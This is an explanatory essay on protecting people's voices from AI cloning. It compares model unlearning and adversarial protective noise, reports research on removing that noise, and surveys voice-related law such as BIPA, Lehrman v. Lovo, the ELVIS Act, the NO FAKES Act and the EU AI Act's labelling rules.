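The method requires no training and only one recorded sentence from the listed speaker. It was partly effective for people outside the training data, lowering similarity from 0.668 to 0.488, but it also raised the word error rate from 2.0% to 3.3%. Unlisted speakers should notice no change, because the software does not alter their speech.

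That assumes the software can identify who is on the list. Lee and colleagues propose keeping a pool of listed speakers' embeddings, but their results cover only how well the voice changes after a speaker has been identified as listed. In practice, the software would have to compare every user's sample with the pool, as with a block list, and would make more false matches as the pool grew.

### The opt-out paradox

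A person who wants to keep their voice out of a cloning model has to give the developer a recording of it. Kim and colleagues used about 20 minutes of speech per listed speaker and set aside five of those minutes for testing. The remaining 15 minutes are 300 times the three seconds needed to make a clone.

How much this matters depends on who is refusing. An actor with hundreds of hours of speech online gives away very little by sending in another 20 minutes, but a private individual whose only public recording is a voicemail greeting would create the kind of recording they wanted to keep from strangers. They would also have to repeat this for every developer and trust each one to store the recording safely.

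A developer could delete the recordings after retraining, but would need them again for its next model. Keeping only speaker embeddings, as Lee and colleagues suggest, exposes less, but some cloning models can work from an embedding alone, so a leaked one might still be usable with the right model. The collection would also be a labelled set of voices belonging to people who particularly don't want to be cloned.

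The developer also has to check that the voice belongs to the person making the request. Otherwise someone could get a rival narrator's voice blocked. Checking consent to a clone poses the same problem, and a service could use the same live phrase for both.

### Copies that people have already downloaded

Unlearning changes only the developer's copy of a model. Anyone who downloaded F5-TTS in 2024 can keep using that version.

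For an unreleased model, retraining has an advantage over a block list because it builds the refusal into the parameters. Users can delete a block list from downloaded software or switch off a method like Lee and colleagues'. Kim and colleagues tested whether further training could undo the refusal. With 15 minutes of audio from each of the ten listed speakers, similarity for those speakers rose back to 0.735, although the model became bad at copying anyone else. With one minute each, similarity stayed at 0.162. The refusal therefore holds against someone who has only a short clip, but a fraudster would choose another model.

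### Noise that misleads the model

Protective noise is a faint sound that a speaker adds to a recording with software before publishing it, so it doesn't depend on the developers of cloning models. People still hear the same voice, but a cloning model that uses the recording as its reference sample produces the wrong one.

The idea dates from 2021, and Yu, Zhai and Zhang (2023), in *AntiFake*, developed it for cases where the speaker can't know which model an impostor will use. Many cloning models contain an encoder that turns the sample into a speaker embedding. If *x* is the recording, δ the added noise and *E* the encoder, the software looks for a δ that

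makes *E*(*x* + δ) as different as possible from *E*(*x*), while keeping δ hard to hear

The software builds up the noise in small steps, each time calculating which tiny changes to the waveform would move the speaker embedding furthest. If the original embedding is (3, 4) and the noise moves it to (4, −3), the cosine similarity between them is (12 − 12)/25 = 0, and the model copies a voice unrelated to the speaker's.

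Noise that works against one encoder may not work against another. In tests of their tool, AntiFake, Yu and colleagues counted a clone as stopped if it fooled speaker verification software without the noise but not with it. Against ElevenLabs, whose encoder they didn't know, noise computed with a single encoder stopped at most 17% of clones, while noise computed with four encoders together stopped 97.7%. Across five cloning systems the figure was above 95%, although four of those systems used encoders that AntiFake had been designed around.

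The protection lowers sound quality. In AntiFake's user test, 24 people rated protected speech 3.54 out of 5, and all could still transcribe it correctly. Each clip lasted a few seconds and took over three minutes to process on a powerful graphics card.

*SafeSpeech* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also aims to stop people from fine-tuning a model on protected recordings. AntiFake tends to produce a clean clone of the wrong person, which a fraudster could still use to hide their own voice. SafeSpeech tries to make the clone unusable by adding noise to the recording, computed to push a stand-in speech model's output towards random sound. The noise shifts each point in the waveform by at most about 3% of the waveform's maximum.

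After fine-tuning on protected speech, the stand-in model had a word error rate of 99.6%, compared with 24.0% after training on clean speech. SafeSpeech also worked against zero-shot models it was not designed for. On F5-TTS, it reduced similarity from 0.885 to 0.094. It was least effective on FishSpeech, where similarity was 0.301. Zhang and colleagues count any score above 0.25 as a successful clone, so the average FishSpeech clone still succeeded.

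In a survey of 80 people, participants judged the protected and original recordings to be from the same speaker in 98% of answers. But the protected speech scored only 3.19 out of 5 for naturalness, which a podcaster might not accept. Computing the protective noise for one speaker took about 11 seconds.

### Whether the protection survives cleaning

An impostor who gets a poor clone may suspect that the recording is protected and try to clean it before cloning it again. Yu and colleagues tested four simple kinds of audio processing and found AntiFake fairly robust to them. They warned that better cleaning software might be developed, and it appeared less than two years later.

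In *De-AntiFake*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested AntiFake and two similar tools against six cloning models. They started with 739 clones of unprotected speech, each of which had fooled at least one of two speaker verification systems. They then repeated the cloning with protected speech, first as it was and then after software had rebuilt it to resemble ordinary clean speech. The table shows how many clones passed verification, with a range where the two systems differed.

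| Protection | Clones accepted before cleaning | Clones accepted after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15–16% | 66–76% |
| AttackVC | 11% | 75–86% |
| VoiceGuard | 4% | 72–83% |

Cleaning removed most of the protection. Twenty listeners also found that clones made from cleaned speech sounded more like the real speaker. *TTS-Guard*, a 2026 paper on a different problem, similarly reports that this cleaning reduced AntiFake's protection rate from 97% to 41%.

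Even before any cleaning, AntiFake was weaker against the two models in Fan and colleagues' test that it had not been tuned for. Between 33% and 46% of those clones passed, compared with 2.3% on ElevenLabs in 2023. This suggests that combining four encoders doesn't protect reliably against an unfamiliar model.

A speaker could try to design noise that survives the cleaning software. Fan and colleagues tried this with one of the protection tools and one cloning model, using full knowledge of the cleaner, and over 80% of the clones still passed one of the verification systems. They warn that such protection tools may give people a false sense of security.

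The evidence on SafeSpeech, which was not part of that test, is more mixed. In *RVCBench*, Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested it independently on 18 downloadable models, and it disrupted most of them. An ordinary noise-removal program did not bring the clones back to normal, but that program is designed to remove background noise such as traffic, while Fan and colleagues' cleaner targets protective noise. When Zhang and colleagues tried the same program earlier with fine-tuning, similarity rose from 0.204 to 0.284, which is again above their threshold for a successful clone.

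*Silence-the-Mimic* (2026) describes a faster tool that protects a clip in one to four seconds. After cleaning, verification software still rejected over 90% of the clones from the one model tested. The cleaning used the same four kinds of processing that AntiFake had withstood in 2023, so the result is little evidence that the new tool would withstand stronger methods.

A speaker can't change a recording that strangers have already saved, so the noise protecting it has to withstand later cloning models and cleaning methods. An impostor can also try several clips. If each cleaned clip had an independent 66% chance of giving a usable clone, three clips would give a 96% chance of at least one. Clips of one person aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but imperfect protection on every clip still protects a speaker less than the result for a single clip suggests.

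### Who has to act, and who benefits

| | Unlearning | Protective noise |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | every developer whose model could copy the voice | the speaker, or whoever publishes the recording |
| What the speaker hands over | a voice sample, to each developer | nothing, if the software runs on their own computer |
| Recordings already public | covered, on models that the developer has changed | not covered |
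| Models already downloaded | not covered | covered, if the noise works on them and survives cleaning |
| Cost to others | slightly worse clones for some unlisted speakers | slightly worse sound for listeners |

Neither method does much for someone whose voice is already online if the impostor uses a downloaded model. Unlearning suits a well-known actor best, because it covers old recordings and the actor loses little privacy by supplying another sample. But it works only on services whose developers cooperate, and those services could get much of the same benefit from a block list.

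Protective noise makes more sense for a person with few public recordings, such as a teenager about to post a first video. Even then, one unprotected clip in a friend's video is enough for a three-second sample. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and advise people to limit which recordings of them are public, for example by removing their names from other people's posts. Doing so doesn't reduce sound quality, and no later software can undo it, but it is hard for anyone who speaks in public for a living.

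Protective noise can also block a clone that the speaker wants. Someone who adds it to every family video and later loses the ability to speak might need those recordings to recreate their voice. Keeping the unprotected originals somewhere private would avoid this problem.

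## What the law says about using someone's voice

No single law covers voice cloning. Different rules apply when a company collects recordings, when it sells a clone, and when someone uses the clone to make a phone call or posts its speech online. Most of these rules are older than zero-shot models, and courts have only begun to work out how they apply to cloning.

### When a voice becomes biometric data

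Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a recording of an identifiable person is personal data. A company that trains a model on such recordings needs a legal basis, but not necessarily consent. It can instead argue that it has a legitimate interest that the speakers' rights don't outweigh.

The rules are stricter for biometric data, meaning data from technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics that allows or confirms their unique identification. A company that processes such data to identify someone needs their explicit consent, unless one of a few other exceptions applies. A bank that turns a customer's voice into a speaker embedding for voice login is using it to identify the customer. A cloning service may compute the same kind of embedding only to copy the speaker, so it can argue that the ordinary rules apply. This argument is weaker for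 a service that compares the sample with a live consent statement, as Speechify does, because the comparison confirms who is speaking. The extra check may therefore bring the service under the stricter rules, though the service can ask for explicit consent in the same recording.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), from 2008, covers voiceprints along with fingerprints and face scans. Before collecting one, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. The requirement doesn't depend on how the company's interests compare with the speaker's. A stranger who uploads a clip of the speaker and ticks a box can't sign the release for them. Speakers can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

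Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) doesn't define "voiceprint", so courts have to decide when a company has gone beyond making an ordinary recording. In *Delgado v. Meta*, an Illinois woman accuses Meta of collecting voiceprints without permission. According to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*, a federal judge in California refused to end the case before trial because it was still in dispute whether Meta had obtained her recordings in a way that could identify her. *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, concludes that companies run a legal risk if their processing could identify people, even if they never use it for that. On this reading, a cloning service's embeddings could well count as voiceprints.

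Account terms can defeat such claims. In September 2026 another California judge dismissed a voiceprint case against Meta because the plaintiff had agreed to the company's use of his data when he signed up (Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*). A narrator whose audiobook a company copied from the internet may not have agreed to any terms.

In May 2026 a group of Illinois narrators, journalists and podcasters sued nine companies under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). According to Common Dreams, the defendants are Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Samsung. The plaintiffs' lawyers, Loevy + Loevy, allege in *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026) that ElevenLabs extracted a voiceprint from each recording and embedded it in its models. Their *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026) names Voicebox and cites Meta's decision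 to withhold the model, and its contracts with actors such as Judi Dench, as evidence that the company could have complied.

Google and Meta asked the courts to dismiss the cases against them that summer, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). Kaamel's *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?* reports Google's argument that the plaintiffs haven't said which recordings it trained on or given facts showing that it extracted voiceprints.

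The technical evidence gives this defence some support. Voicebox's training didn't require a separate set of numbers for each speaker, though CosyVoice 2 does use a speaker embedding, which is much more like a voiceprint. Kim and colleagues' retraining experiment also showed that a good clone of a narrator doesn't prove that the developer trained on that narrator's voice. But only the companies know what they trained on, so the narrators can hardly supply the details unless a court orders the companies to disclose them.

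### Lehrman v. Lovo

A right of publicity lets people control the commercial use of their identity. In the US it comes mainly from state law, and it covered imitated voices long before AI voice cloning. In 1988 a federal appeals court allowed the singer Bette Midler to sue over a Ford commercial in which another singer imitated her. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage's case against Lovo tests whether existing law also protects working voice actors who, unlike Midler, are not famous.

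Sage recorded scripts for $400 in 2019 and Lehrman for $1,200 in 2020. Both asked beforehand what the recordings were for. Lehrman's client promised to use them only for academic research. Sage's client said they were test scripts for radio advertisements and that nobody outside the company would hear them. According to the actors, one client was a Lovo employee and the other a co-founder. Lovo then sold Lehrman's voice as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman". It later told the actors' lawyers that it had made both characters from these recordings, with full permission.

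In July 2025, J. Paul Oetken, a federal judge in New York, decided which claims against Lovo could continue (*Opinion and Order*, 2025). At this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation, so the ruling doesn't establish that Lovo did anything wrong.

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | survived | messages on Fiverr limited how Lovo could use the recordings |
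| New York Civil Rights Law | survived | "voice" includes a digital clone |
| New York consumer law | survived | Lovo allegedly sold customers commercial rights it didn't have |
| Copyright, Sage's own recording | survived | Lovo allegedly used part of it in promotion |
| Copyright, training | dismissed, but the actors could amend it | the complaint didn't explain what training involves |
| Copyright, speech from the clones | dismissed | imitating a voice doesn't copy a recording |
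| Federal trademark law, false association | dismissed | the voices didn't serve as trademarks |
| Federal trademark law, false advertising | dismissed | Lovo advertised the voices as clones |
| Fraud | dismissed | it repeated the contract claim and showed no recoverable loss |
| Unjust enrichment, conversion, unfair competition | dismissed | the Civil Rights Law replaces these claims |

Copyright protects a recording but not the voice in it. US law explicitly allows a new recording that imitates the sounds of an old one, however good the imitation. A clone that reads new words therefore doesn't infringe the copyright in its reference sample.

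Oetken accepted that a voice can sometimes work like a trademark, even if its owner isn't a celebrity. But a trademark identifies the source of a product, and the actors were trying to protect their voices as the product itself. If trademark law allowed that, he reasoned, performers could sue anyone in the same trade who happened to sound like them.

The New York Civil Rights Law fits cloning much better, because it forbids using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Lovo argued that the law must exclude digital replicas of living people, since the state had amended it in 2021 specifically to cover replicas of the dead. Oetken disagreed. New York's highest court had already held that a computer-generated image could count as a portrait of a living person, and he saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly. He added that AI might make the misuse worse, since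 a short sample could allegedly produce a clone "capable of saying anything, forever".

Claims under this law normally expire one year after first publication, and Lovo had published the voices more than a year before the lawsuit. Oetken let the claim continue because each new piece of speech the software produces may restart the one-year period. He also wrote that Lovo's customers could be liable under the same law, so a business that buys a stock voice for an advertisement could face a claim from an actor it has never heard of.

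The ruling doesn't bind other courts. The law covers only advertising and trade, so it probably wouldn't help someone whose voice a scammer uses on the phone, and it might not help the *Skyrim* actors against a fan who gives away a modification.

The case may never produce a verdict. The actors opposed another attempt by Lovo to dismiss one of their claims in Pollock Cohen's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Sixth Cause of Action* (2025). Before a hearing set for June 2026, Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a company's assets, and Oetken paused the case on 28 May. Lovo listed assets of $245,224, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026). The actors had hoped to represent everyone whose voice Lovo used without permission, and each person's share of that sum would be small.

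In another case, David Greene, a former host at the US broadcaster NPR, is suing Google over an AI voice in its NotebookLM software. A California judge has rejected Google's argument that the complaint had no legal basis, according to *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026). The case can continue, but Greene still has to prove his claims.

### Laws written for digital replicas

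Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, removes the doubt that Lovo tried to exploit in New York. It defines a voice as a sound readily attributable to a particular person, whether it is their actual voice or a simulation. People can sue anyone who makes their voice available to the public knowing that they hadn't authorised it. Under a later California law, a contract clause that lets a digital replica do a performer's work is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had no lawyer or union to negotiate it.

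There is no equivalent federal right yet. The NO FAKES Act would give everyone in the US, famous or not, control over digital replicas of their voice and appearance. Individuals and companies that produce or distribute an unauthorised replica would be liable (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, the latest action recorded in LegiScan's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would still have to pass the full Senate and the House, where the responsible committee had not considered a companion bill by then, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

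Although the vote was unanimous, three Republican senators raised free-speech concerns, and a Democrat questioned the duties the bill places on online platforms, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*. Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and NetChoice, a technology trade group, oppose the bill. NetChoice says platforms would have a financial incentive to remove lawful material. This worry is reasonable, because a platform could be sued for wrongly keeping a fake but would lose only one clip by wrongly deleting a parody.

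Denmark plans to add a similar right to its copyright law. Irish Legal News' *Denmark responds to deepfake era with copyright protection for faces and voices* describes a ban on sharing realistic digital imitations of people, with exceptions for parody and satire. Parties with more than 80% of the seats in parliament backed the plan, but the rules were still a proposal on 1 June 2026, according to IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules deepfakes* (2026).

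Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026), in *Copyright or personality rights?*, call the use of copyright for this purpose fundamentally flawed. Copyright normally rewards people for creating something, and nobody creates their own voice in that sense. Oetken's ruling shows how badly ordinary copyright fits a voice, though a parliament can add a new right to any law it chooses. A more practical limit is that large platforms would only have to block illegal clips in Denmark, so people elsewhere could still hear them (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

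### Deceptive calls

In February 2024, weeks after the Biden robocall, the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) confirmed that existing limits on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" also apply to AI-generated voices. Such calls remain legal under the same conditions as other robocalls, according to *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), although some headlines presented the ruling as a ban. A telemarketer, for example, needs prior written consent from the person being called. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) explains that the limits apply even when a live operator controls the voice.

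The rule protects only the person who answers the phone, so a company could comply with it while using an actor's voice without permission, as long as the customers it called had consented to the calls.

The Federal Trade Commission's impersonation rule, also from 2024, forbids posing as a government body or a business, as Legal Dive reports. It lets the FTC seek civil penalties and refunds for victims. The rule covers a scammer who uses a sheriff's deputy's voice to demand money, but not one who poses as a grandchild. The FTC proposed extending the rule to cover impersonation of individuals and later scheduled a hearing on the proposal. Pretending to be a grandchild to get money is already fraud, so the extension would mainly give the FTC another way to recover money and punish offenders.

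### What the EU requires companies to label

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which sets out the labelling rules, has applied since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that a regulation known as the AI Omnibus postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but kept the original date for the labelling rules. Companies whose generators were already on the market had a grace period to start marking their output, which ended on 2 December 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

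The article requires a provider, such as a company that sells a cloning model, to make generated audio detectable as artificial by software, as far as technically feasible. A watermark or signed metadata can do this. A deployer, meaning someone who uses the system professionally, must tell the audience when a clip is a deepfake. This duty doesn't apply to people who use a model privately, because they aren't deployers. For plainly artistic or satirical work, a notice that doesn't spoil the work is enough.

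According to FEDIL's *AI Act update*, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €300,000.

None of these duties depends on whether the speaker agreed. A company that cloned an actor's voice without permission could still comply with Article 50 by watermarking every file and announcing that the voice is artificial. The actor would have to rely on data protection or national law instead.

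### Whether toolmakers should be liable

Lovo allegedly made and sold the two clones itself, so the case gives little guidance on a company whose customer uploads a stranger's voice and uses the clone for fraud.

Consumer Reports argues that cloning products with minimal safeguards may already break consumer protection law. Under federal law, a business practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. A grandparent who receives a fake call never chose the cloning product and can't switch to a safer one. Cloning has real benefits, but most of them would remain if the speaker had to say a consent phrase live, so a company can't easily use them to justify having no check.

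In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's case against the company behind Qchex, a website that let people create cheques without properly verifying that they controlled the bank account. Fraudsters had chosen the accounts and the amounts, but the court held the company responsible for its own part in the harm. The FTC could make a similar argument against a cloning service that accepts any voice once the user ticks a box to confirm consent. But it would have to show that a particular service caused substantial injury, and investigators rarely know which tool a scammer used.

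In 2024, the FTC considered making it unlawful for a firm to provide goods or services that it knows, or has reason to know, are being used for impersonation. Lina Khan, its chair at the time, supported the idea. Legal Dive noted that such a clause could also affect payment platforms. The FTC later decided not to proceed with it "at this time".

"Reason to know" is the difficult part, because every developer of a cloning model knows that somebody will misuse it. If that general knowledge were enough, publishing F5-TTS would be risky even for honest developers. But a company could protect itself by not looking for misuse if the law required knowledge of a particular fraud. In the Illinois complaint against Meta, the lawyers use the company's caution over Voicebox against it. Companies that fear such arguments may prefer not to write their concerns down.

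Tennessee's ELVIS Act makes people liable for distributing software whose primary purpose or function is to produce someone's voice or likeness without authorisation. This would probably cover a model that someone had tuned to imitate one singer and shared online. A general cloning model is harder to fit into the definition, since it works equally well with or without permission.

Opponents of wider liability have a good point about parody. A legal duty to obtain the speaker's consent for every clone would let politicians veto jokes about them, since a politician is unlikely to read out a consent phrase for a satirist. A company can choose to refuse satirists who lack consent, but a law that forced every company to do so would raise a serious free-speech problem. Researchers also need clones to test detectors. The developer of a free model has no customer accounts to monitor and often no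 income to pay damages.

These objections are much stronger against a rule that covers all software than against one that covers only hosted services. A company that receives each sample can ask for a live phrase, make exceptions for satire that listeners won't mistake for the real person, and close an account after a complaint. A developer who published a model two years ago can't do any of this. A duty to take reasonable precautions could allow for that difference, though a small company would want to know in advance which precautions a court would accept.

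### Defendants nobody can find

Most of these laws work best against companies that can be identified, located and made to pay. Someone who clones a voice to steal has usually broken fraud laws already, and another prohibition doesn't make that person easier to identify. The callers who deceived Deborah Del Mastro had her send the money to Mexico, and much of Fideuram's went to China and Hong Kong. When money goes abroad, police in the victim's country need help from foreign authorities, and the money may move again before that help arrives.

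Regulators can sometimes penalize a company between the caller and the recipient, such as the carrier that had to pay over the Biden robocall. These penalties give carriers a reason to check their customers, but they work better against thousands of identical calls than against a single call to one family.

The law is even harder to enforce against people who use downloaded models. Article 50 applies to open-source systems too, so their makers must include a step that marks the audio, but a user can delete that step or keep an older version without it. BIPA applies to individuals as well as companies, so it may cover somebody who runs F5-TTS at home, if copying a voice this way counts as collecting a voiceprint. But the speaker would have to hear the clone and find out who made it before choosing a law to sue under.
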